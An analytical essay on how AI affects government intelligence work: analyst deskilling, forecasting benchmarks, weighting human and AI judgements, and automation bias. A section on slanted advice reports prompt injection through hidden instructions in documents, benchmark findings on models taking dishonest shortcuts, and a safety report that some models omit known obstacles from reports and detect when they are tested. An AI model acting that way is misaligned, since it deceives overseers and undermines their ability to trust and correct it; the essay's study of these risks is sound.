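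Other losses come sooner but don't appear in the accounts. By 2035 the organisation has 41% less senior effort available for problems the AI can't handle, and an average junior takes nine years to become a senior instead of five. The organisation could avoid most of the shortage by giving juniors a fifth of the work the AI can't handle and having them do it without AI. But they would do it less well, and the organisation would lose about 4% of its output each year. A manager judged only on this year's output won't accept that loss.

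The shortage appears only if too few juniors become senior to replace the seniors who retire, after allowing for work AI has taken over. Whether that happens depends on numbers Catrinescu mostly had to assume, including how fast suppliers' AI models learn seniors' work, which nobody has measured. In Catrinescu's model, the need for seniors also falls by 17 to 31% by mid-2026, whereas payroll data show their employment steady or rising. The model doesn't count what juniors learn while working with AI, even if they have to answer for its mistakes. Its dates are therefore illustrative. The finding that junior posts go first is more reliable, since it held in every scenario where junior numbers fell and later recovered.

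Hiring data fit that first step. Catrinescu cites payroll figures showing that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no such gap. However, the European Central Bank and the OECD mostly blame other causes for young people's difficulties. IBM also said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States this year, partly to secure future senior staff.

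Supervisors who judge juniors by their AI-assisted work are slow to notice that the juniors aren't learning. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes a wider problem: if every employer cuts junior posts, employers will have no seniors to hire from one another.

### A five-year hiring freeze

Suppose an intelligence agency has 200 analysts and loses 5% of them each year. It decides that AI can make up for the losses and stops hiring. After five years, about 155 analysts are left. The agency then starts hiring again, but a senior analyst takes eight years to train. When the first replacements are ready, thirteen years after the freeze began, about 103 of the original analysts remain.

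The number of fully trained analysts falls later than the headcount. If the corps hired steadily before the freeze, about 133 of its 200 analysts had at least eight years' experience when the freeze began. For the next eight years, trainees finish training just fast enough to replace the trained analysts who leave, so the number stays at 133. It then drops to 103 over the following five years. The agency has started hiring again before the drop begins, but in year eight it can prevent the drop only by bringing in people trained elsewhere or persuading staff to stay.

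Recovery is also slow. If the agency resumes hiring ten people a year in year five, between six and seven of each intake will still be there eight years later. About five trained analysts leave in that same year, so the corps of trained analysts grows by only one or two a year at first. These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to leave and that new trainees learn as much as earlier ones did. If AI does the work that trainees used to learn from, the number of capable analysts could start falling long before year eight.

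### A field that stops learning

An agency short of experts may hope to borrow them from universities, think tanks or allies. But *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which expertise can run short across a whole field. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a neighbour's army normally mobilises, and knowledge of the case, such as what its troops are doing this week. Someone who works on a case gains both. The case knowledge is useful to that person, but the general knowledge mostly helps others, so people ignore that benefit when deciding how hard to work.

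When AI supplies knowledge about a particular case, people make less effort to learn. The field's general knowledge then falls behind as the world changes. Facts about a case are useless without the general knowledge to interpret them, so making an effort becomes even less worthwhile.

Whether general knowledge disappears entirely depends on whether the elasticity of effort, ε, is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its payoff falls by 1%. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is very small, changes in the world erode it by an amount proportional to X². The payoff to effort is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than erosion as X shrinks, and the remaining knowledge dies out. If ε is below 4, even a small stock grows back, although more accurate AI still leaves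 the field with less knowledge than it had.

Above 4, a field that starts with plenty of knowledge can keep much of it as long as the AI isn't too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, the field's knowledge collapses no matter how much it started with. In the long run, moderately accurate AI can make people in the model better off, but very accurate AI makes them worse off.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this elasticity. They also question the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge, and point out that people might spend the effort they save on work that adds to it. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates knowledge, and find that some knowledge then survives a collapse. The best-known supporting evidence is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter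 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for having no overlapping generations, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

Complete collapse seems unlikely among salaried analysts. An elasticity above 4 means that a 10% fall in the payoff to learning would cut effort by roughly a third or more. Analysts have supervisors, set hours and required courses, so their effort probably wouldn't fall that much. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, acknowledges that knowledge erodes but does not vanish in professions with mandatory training. A gradual loss of expertise is more plausible, and it would still leave an agency with fewer outside experts to consult.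 Acemoglu and colleagues discuss deliberately limiting AI's accuracy, which no ministry would want for its own advice. They also find that wider sharing of what people learn always helps, and an agency could do that without giving up any accuracy.

### Is there a point of no return?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a more alarming claim: once AI is good enough, human skill collapses abruptly and hardly ever comes back. Their model has two equations. H is human skill, D is the share of work people delegate and K is the AI's capability, all between 0 and 1. With the letters for the constants changed to avoid confusion with the earlier model, the equations are:

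dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − fHD

dD/dt = g(K − H)D(1 − D) + sD²(1 − D)

According to the first equation, people gain skill by doing the work they haven't delegated, and they learn faster when they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The constant e, normally 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. According to the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate.

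Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while AI capability (K) was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. They place the threshold for this decline at about 0.85 and estimate from benchmark scores that GPT-4 reached it in 2023. They also say that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

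The evidence for this is thin. Park and colleagues calibrated the forgetting rate f in four fields by fitting it to a single number in each, including the Polish colonoscopy result and the Turkish exam scores. One adjustable parameter can always match one number, so the good fit is no evidence that the equations are right. The Turkish scores also reflect a failure to acquire skill, not forgetting. For pilots, Park and colleagues treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill. A fifth comparison fits 102 average maths scores from 15 countries well with only three parameters. But it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation and involves only the first equation, so it cannot test for a threshold.

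The threshold near K = 0.85 appears only in the simulation, which adds random variation that tips some people into dependence early. In the two equations alone, full human skill remains a stable outcome until K reaches 1. The threshold moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 as the simulation's settings change, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

The near-irreversible loss follows largely from assuming that people with no skill can barely learn. Caosun and Aral assume that learning doesn't depend on existing skill, and in their model half the lost skill returns within 2.3 years of unaided practice. Neither team measured recovery. Even in Park and colleagues' model, making e 25 times smaller made recovery only 2.8 times longer, because learning speeds up once people know something. A ministry can also get that first bit of skill from retired analysts or a university. *Skill erosion, individual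 memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a model in which the point when people return to unaided work depends on how fast they can relearn the skill and not on how fast they lost it. An agency worried about permanent loss should therefore first protect its ability to teach.

### Why governments are tempted

The three-year manager's choice is more likely in government, where most budgets are annual and ministers and agency heads often leave within a few years. This year's accounts show the salary saved on an unfilled junior post, but not that the agency will lack a senior analyst in 2034. Junior posts are also the easiest to cut, because the agency can leave vacancies open without dismissing anyone and so meets little resistance. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the same pattern in organisations generally, where good short-term output from AI hides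 a decline in staff's abilities.

A company that loses skill may find out when customers complain, but nobody relies on an agency's fallback team until the AI fails. If a crisis in which the AI is unusable comes once in thirty years, a director who serves for three years has about a one in ten chance of facing it. Nine times out of ten, a director who pays to keep the team ready will leave without having needed it. The agency can keep a contingency plan on file even if the people it names no longer know how to do the work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about the same problem in firms, calls such a fallback "fictional".

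Yet governments maintain armies in peacetime and fire stations in towns with few fires, so short budgets don't make neglect inevitable. Government careers are also often long, so an agency has more time than most firms to benefit from the people it trains. But armies and fire services train regularly, and the public would notice if they disappeared, whereas few people outside a foreign ministry would notice if it lost its last specialist on a neighbour's army.

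### When letting a skill go is the right choice

A rational agency may be right to accept the loss. In the table, the manager with the ten-year horizon knowingly chooses a future with less skill and still comes out ahead. If AI improves so much that it produces more on its own than the analyst ever did, full automation is the best choice in Caosun and Aral's model, and the analyst's old skill no longer matters for everyday work. An agency that hires a recruit today and trains them for eight years is betting that their skill will still be useful at the end of 2034. If AI does the work much better by then, the recruit will have spent eight years learning the wrong thing, and the agency will have spent eight years of salary that could have gone to embassy reporting or better inspections.

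Like the comparison with calculators, this argument is weaker when applied to the ability to reach a judgement from raw reports, which the agency also needs for its check and its fallback. If giving up this ability were a mistake, the agency would have lost one of its best ways of noticing. Having too few trained analysts also takes longer to correct than having too many, because new ones may take eight years to arrive, while surplus analysts can be given other work within months.

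An agency can reasonably let some skills go and keep others, provided that the person who decides will still be accountable for the result after the current budget ends. A director who will leave in three years has little reason to weigh losses expected in year eight, even if they foresee them clearly. A legislature or a permanent civil service head is better placed to weigh those losses if they regularly receive results from tests of what the analysts can do without AI.

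## What can human analysts add when AI forecasts as well as they do?

A legislature that tests analysts without AI may find that they forecast no better than the ministry's AI system, or somewhat worse. The ministry can still gain from listening to them if they tend to make different mistakes from the AI system and the ministry gives their views the right weight.

### How well AI forecasts

Researchers usually compare AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, scores both on two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions from statistical series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and takes market questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

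In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In a newspaper column, Tim Harford gave overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. On this index, always answering 50% would score 50 and perfect foresight would score 100.

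Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects, however, that the human score comes from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but in randomised trials, teams have forecast better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

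For each market question, ForecastBench shows both human and AI entrants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price. Copying it would have scored about 71, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi.

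The benchmark's baseline models scored 68.1 on market questions when they were given the market price and 51.5 when they weren't, so without the price they were barely better than someone who always answers 50%. Those models lack the search tools and other components that Cassi's system has, and nobody has published the same comparison for Cassi. But a ministry will rarely find a market price for the questions it cares about, such as whether a neighbour will mobilise in the next thirty days. It should therefore test any system on those questions before relying on a benchmark score.

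Live contests avoid the problem of the old human baseline. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning system. The human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

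FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, uses stronger opponents. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. A negative score in the table means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means giving the actual outcome a probability roughly 1% higher in relative terms, such as 50.5% instead of 50%.

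| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Did the professionals win significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest figures on 1 December. The professionals led by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. This implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could be as large as about six points in either direction. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

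On questions of this kind, AI forecasts about as well as the best people, and it has caught up very quickly. Most ministry analysts are not superforecasters, so AI probably already forecasts better than many of them. Governments have started to buy these forecasts. Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

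### Questions the contests leave out

Questions in forecasting contests mostly ask whether something will happen in the next few months. A minister is more likely to ask a conditional question, such as "If we impose sanctions, will the neighbour mobilise?" The blog Astral Codex Ten reports, from conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually, and they were preparing a new test.

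Even a good conditional forecast can mislead the minister, who needs to know what sanctions would cause. Governments tend to impose sanctions when they already fear an attack, so mobilisation may be more likely in months with sanctions even if sanctions have no effect on it. Nobody can replay a real crisis without the sanctions, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcomes differ.

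Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts several years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously. Human experts don't have a strong record on such forecasts, though. Harford recalls that in a study Philip Tetlock published in 2005, political experts were about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts.

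AI progress is a fourth weak area. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have both underestimated its pace every year. In summer 2026, both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. A ministry that had asked a superforecaster to check its AI's forecast on this question would have got the same wrong answer from both.

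### Why a less accurate judge can still help

Suppose the ministry's AI and one of its analysts each estimate a number, such as how many troops are near the border. Neither is consistently too high or too low. The AI's typical error (its standard deviation) is sA and the analyst's is sH. The error correlation between them is r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the ministry gives the analyst's estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

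variance = (1 − w)²sA² + w²sH² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sA·sH

Ignoring the analyst means setting w to 0, which leaves a variance of sA². Increasing w slightly from there has two effects. It reduces the AI's contribution, at a rate of 2sA², and it brings in errors that the two share, at a rate of 2r·sA·sH. The analyst's own separate errors barely matter yet, because they depend on w². The first effect is larger whenever r is below sA/sH, and the analyst then deserves some weight. The best weight is:

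w = (sA² − r·sA·sH) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH)

Suppose an analyst's errors are 50% larger than the AI's, with sA equal to 1 and sH equal to 1.5. The AI alone has an error variance of 1.

| Error correlation (r) | Best weight for the analyst | Variance with the best weight | Variance if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.99 | 1.26 |
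| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.31 |

If their errors are unrelated, combining this clearly less accurate analyst's forecasts with the AI's reduces the error variance by almost a third, which makes the typical error about 17% smaller. At a correlation of 0.6 the gain is too small to justify a salary, and at 0.67 it disappears. If the analyst were as accurate as the AI, combining their forecasts would help at any correlation below 1, and at 0.6 the variance would fall by 20%. Equal accuracy is therefore a reason to combine human and AI forecasts, if their errors differ enough.

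It is unclear how much the errors of human analysts and AI differ. Metaculus reported that in FutureEval's spring season the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. That suggests that each side had its own weaknesses, but the published results don't include the correlation between their errors. On ForecastBench, people and machines saw the same market prices, which probably made their errors more alike. The next section covers how a ministry can keep its analysts' errors independent of its AI's.

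A ministry would have to estimate the correlation from its own record, which would probably be too short to give a precise figure. After thirty resolved questions, an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. But the weight doesn't have to be exact, because any weight less than twice the best one beats ignoring the analyst. In the example, a ministry that gave the analyst only 10% would improve the forecast at all three correlations, with a variance of 0.83 at 0, 0.91 at 0.3 and 0.99 at 0.6. Giving both equal weight would make the forecast worse in two of the three cases.

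FutureEval's results show how a group's forecast can get worse when weak forecasters have too much say. In the summer season, the median forecast of the ten best bots was almost level with the professionals, but when Wilson's analysis included all 274 bots, the bot team trailed the professionals by 12 points. The ministry faces the same risk if it lets every desk officer vote on a forecast.

### Why people often make AI advice worse

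Experiments on people working with AI look much less encouraging than the formula. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. The combination tended to beat both partners when the human was the stronger one, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was stronger.

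Those experiments used AI systems far weaker than today's, but their finding is still relevant because better AI outperforms its human partner in more tasks.

Both results can be true because the formula calculates the benefit of using the right weight, while the experiments measured what people did. Typically, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. They chose a new weight for every case, often without knowing when their own judgement was better than the AI's.

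Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and an analyst is right on 80, with unrelated errors. They agree on 74 questions and disagree on 26, of which the AI is right on 18 and the analyst on eight. If the analyst overrides the AI whenever they disagree, they correct eight errors and introduce 18, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. To improve on the AI, the analyst has to recognise which disagreements they are right about. If they override it on four of the eight questions where they are right and only two of the 18 where they are wrong, accuracy rises to 92%.

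The disagreement is useful even if nobody can tell at first who is right. The AI is wrong on two of the 74 questions where it and the analyst agree (about 3%), and on eight of the 26 where they disagree (31%). If the ministry can investigate only about a quarter of its forecasts in depth, it should choose the ones on which they disagree, which include eight of the AI's ten errors. Analysts can help in this way without being better than the AI or winning the argument.

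This requires analysts to make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. An analyst who starts from the AI's 4% and adjusts it will disagree with the AI less often, including when it is wrong. In many of the experiments, people started from the AI's answer, which is another reason their results were worse than the formula allows.

A fixed weight would also be a mistake when the analyst has facts that the AI lacks. A specialist who sees that field hospitals have moved is likely to forecast much better than usual on that one question, and the ministry should give her forecast more weight. But people who are merely confident also feel that their case is special, so the ministry can ask them to name the fact, give it to the AI and see whether the forecast changes. If it does, the analyst has contributed information. If it doesn't, the disagreement is about what the fact means, and someone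 senior should hear both arguments.

Analysts may also gain from making the forecast themselves. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast with asking it for an essay. The essay may be good, but the person who asked for it has missed out on the thinking. Harford also cites a finding by Tetlock and two colleagues that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. A ministry that only reads AI forecasts misses these benefits, although they would be hard to quantify.

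### Which AI errors people catch

Some AI errors are obvious to anyone who looks. For example, AI forecasting systems can't always read web pages that people can read, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen. The forecaster expects this problem to be relatively easy to fix.

For now, a junior officer who can't forecast a war may still check a neighbouring country's railway website and find a notice of cancelled trains that the AI system missed. But few people who read a polished two-page summary will check the website.

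Errors of judgement, such as misjudging which research is worth doing, are harder to catch because no answer key exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed AI models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Experienced researchers had given clear preferences on all 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of pairs, while other researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

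The gap between people and models may be smaller than these figures suggest. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues also kept only the pairs on which the researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores, which raises agreement among people. Before discussion, agreement was only 53%, barely above chance. And because the models are scored against human preferences, a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points when it disagreed with them. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

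Agencies may find the researchers' method of reaching agreement useful. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with those of another pair who had not been in the conversation. The preferences people felt strongly about after discussion matched the other pair's 68% of the time. Some of the initial disagreements had mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. An agency with only one human checker will make mistakes that a second person could have corrected in a few minutes.

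Expert teams have found similar weaknesses in AI help with scientific work. Anthropic's safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model cited papers only superficially related to the problem, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered. Yet 13 of the 16 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. An intelligence analyst might likewise get an AI draft that is quick and thorough but gives a minor troop movement the same prominence as the cancellation of all military leave.

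Telling the Future lists comparable flaws in forecasting systems: overconfidence, mistakes in applying probability and a failure to see some connections that other forecasters would make. The forecaster thinks these flaws will be harder to fix than unreadable web pages, though probably not impossible. The forecaster also now believes that judgement matters less in forecasting than it seemed. People often use it as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do. An AI can do that analysis, for example by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If so, an agency should expect the list of errors that only people catch to shrink, and should keep checking what is still on it.

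Forecasting is also only part of an analyst's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### What the report leaves out

Omissions in an AI report are harder to catch than wrong statements, because the reader sees nothing to question. OpenAI tested its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and found them "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In its release notes, OpenAI gives the example of a missing file and says that extra instructions substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its programming tool.

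Suppose the ministry's defence attaché sends a cable every Monday, and one week it doesn't arrive. The AI writes its monthly assessment from the other reports without mentioning the gap. Every sentence in the assessment is true, and the 4% estimate may be reasonable given the reports the system had. Someone who knows the attaché's routine would ask where the cable was and find out whether the cause was a computer fault or events at the border. Comparing the system's forecasts with outcomes would never reveal the problem.

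People who check AI reports for omissions need a list of what the reports should contain, made without the AI's help. It might include the embassies that normally report, the inspections due that month and the figures used in the last assessment. A well-designed AI system could also produce such a list, and would be more thorough than most people, but the person checking the report has to be able to tell whether the list is complete.

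### When the error is slanted

The formula assumes that neither judge consistently errs in one direction, but slanted advice repeatedly favours some interest, such as that of the supplier, a foreign government or an official who hopes for good news. Training data can cause a slant without anyone intending it, and an attacker or a dishonest developer can introduce one deliberately.

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect slant, because a system can be accurate on almost every question and slanted on the few that matter most to somebody. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is 30% and the system reports 15%, its expected score is worse by (0.30 − 0.15)², or 0.0225, than if it had reported 30%. If it does this on two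 questions out of 100, its average score worsens by 0.00045. Dominus's 95% interval for Cassi's edge over the market price runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403, so a change of that size would be too small to detect.

Forecast scores also don't measure what a system recommends, which questions it raises with a minister or how it describes the options. A system could give perfectly calibrated probabilities and still mention only the risks of the policy it disfavours.

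A foreign government can slant an AI's advice without access to the system by hiding instructions in documents the AI will read, a technique called prompt injection. The company Gray Swan tested how well models resist it, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against the best model and 94.3% against the worst. A neighbour that wanted to conceal its mobilisation could hide such instructions in its press releases, which the ministry's system reads every day.

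Accurate forecasts are also weak evidence that a system is honest in other respects. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures how often models take dishonest shortcuts to complete a task. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11% of the time, Google's Gemini 75% and xAI's Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Google DeepMind and xAI also produced two of the systems that matched superforecasters, although those entries may have used different models from the ones CheatBench tested. This evidence is indirect, because cheating on a task isn't the same as slanting advice to a government. Test results may also be unreliable. According to OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. A system that can tell a test from real use could score well on honesty and behave differently at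 work.

Averaging in a human view removes only part of the AI's slant. If the analyst has a weight of 23%, as in the example with a correlation of 0.3, 77% of the slant remains in the combined estimate. Analysts can do more by helping to find the slant. An evaluator can compare the analysts' estimates with the AI's on each topic and look for topics where the AI's are nearly always higher or nearly always lower.

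With the error sizes from the example and a correlation of 0.3, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 1.5 times the AI's typical error. A slant half as large as that typical error would be detectable after about 38 questions on the slanted topic. Comparing the AI with actual outcomes would reveal it after about 16, so outcomes are the better test where they exist. But the AI can be compared with analysts before the outcomes are known, and on questions that never get a clear answer, such as how likely a coup was last year.

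A persistent gap between the human analysts and the AI shows that they lean differently, but not which of them is slanted. It could be the analysts, as the earlier accounts of American analysts avoiding conclusions the White House would dislike show. To find out, someone has to check a few of the disputed cases against the original reports and see which side left something out.

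## What makes a human judgement independent of the AI?

Analysts' estimates can reveal a slant in the AI's estimates only if the analysts reached theirs independently, and an analyst's signature on an AI assessment is poor evidence of that. Suppose the ministry requires an analyst to approve every AI assessment before it goes to the minister. The analyst reads the two pages about the annual exercise, finds them convincing and signs. The minister can infer only that the AI's account convinced someone who had just read it, even though the signature looks like a second opinion.

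An analyst's signature makes a named person answerable for the assessment. But the analyst's agreement is evidence for the assessment only to the extent that the analyst had information the AI didn't select, used a separate method, reached a view before seeing the AI's answer, was free to disagree, and could get a disagreement to the decision-maker.

### Information the AI did not select

If the ministry receives 1,000 reports a month and the AI passes 40 of them to an analyst, the analyst can find mistakes in how the AI interpreted those 40 by reading carefully, but can't find mistakes in how it chose them. If the AI mistook reports of field hospitals moving for routine medical news, the analyst never sees them. An analyst who reads only AI-written summaries can check even less, because summaries also lose details that might have made a reader suspicious, such as identical wording in three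 press items.

An analyst who reads the same material as the AI can be worthless as a second opinion. In the earlier weighting example, an analyst whose errors were 50% larger than the AI's stopped being useful when the correlation between their errors reached 0.67. The correlation is that high if gaps in the material cause all the AI's errors, and the analyst makes the same errors plus some unrelated ones. If the gaps cause only half of the AI's error variance, the correlation is 0.33. Combining the two estimates then gives an error variance 11% lower than the AI's alone, compared with 31% lower if their errors were unrelated.

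Access to all 1,000 reports would solve the selection problem, but only for facts that somebody reported. An agency also needs channels that bring in new facts without going through the AI. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI spreads. One reason is that AI makes satellite imagery and other technical collection cheap for everyone, so more of an agency's advantage comes from what only people can obtain. Examples are a foreign leader's intentions, files on computers with no network connection, and off-switches for AI systems, which their builders would want to hide from those systems.

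Another reason is disinformation. A hostile state might generate ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. If an agency intercepted them all, only 9% of its recordings would be real, and it might be unable to tell which. An agent inside that government may know which calls took place, even if not what was said. Mulligan adds that AI may make electronic messages too insecure or too easy to fake, but officers could still meet an agent briefly or leave a message in a hiding place.

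Mulligan, a former CIA officer, defends the value of the agency's traditional work but also describes how AI weakens it. An agent who has lost access to secrets can give a language model some names, an organisation chart and past reports, and get plausible new "intelligence" to sell. Cheap surveillance also makes it harder to meet agents safely. A human source gives the analyst independent information only if the analyst reads the original report, not an AI summary that mixes it with other material.

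Civilian agencies can get independent facts from inspections. According to the US National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's stock of about 500 tonnes of uranium material once a year. An inspector on site can establish whether the material is still there, which an analyst cannot do from press reports. American agencies warned that Iraq could divert some of the material between these annual inspections. UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and in 2002 the American agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes.

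### A separate method

An analyst who has every raw report can still adopt the AI's way of thinking about them because, as Debora Pfaff argues, AI affects how people frame a problem. Human colleagues also influence each other's framing, but an AI can do so repeatedly, at every stage and for many analysts at once. Pfaff expects this to push analysts towards the most common interpretation.

The ministry's system might ask whether the troops at the border are there for an exercise or an attack. An analyst could carefully weigh the evidence for both and never consider that the neighbour's president might have sent those units away from the capital out of distrust. *Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026) also raises a concern about timing. People's ideas are vague at the start of an investigation, and an AI may offer them a clear story before they have formed their own. In a criminal case,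 it might connect the clues by assuming whatever facts are missing.

These arguments are plausible, but neither Pfaff nor Cheng and Houben measured the effect. The closest evidence Cheng and Houben cite is about people working together, who may fix on a colleague's early insight without checking it properly.

Pfaff makes five recommendations to intelligence agencies:

- Require analysts to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used.
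- Strengthen or enforce rules that require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured analytic techniques.
- Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that the tools don't all push analysts towards the same answer.
- Train analysts to understand AI's limitations and evaluate its output critically.
- Keep audit logs, validate AI-derived judgements and review cases in which they led to mistakes.

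Labels and logs help a reviewer find out later where the AI influenced an assessment, but they don't provide a second view of the problem. Alternative analysis can provide one if the analysts choose the question themselves. A devil's advocate who argues against the AI's conclusion may still be accepting its assumption that the only possibilities are a military exercise and an attack.

Training on its own is also a weak safeguard. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Doctors randomly assigned to receive suggestions with serious errors inserted scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully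 protect the doctors from the errors.

A separate method can still use modern tools. An analyst who estimates the risk of mobilisation from diesel purchases and railway timetables uses a different method from a system that reads official statements, even if the analyst does the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

### A judgement formed first

The best evidence on how experts respond to wrong AI answers comes from radiology, where researchers can later establish whether a patient had cancer. For the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

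| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column, and nobody read the same mammograms without a suggestion for comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice.

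In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British cancer-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a real AI system. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

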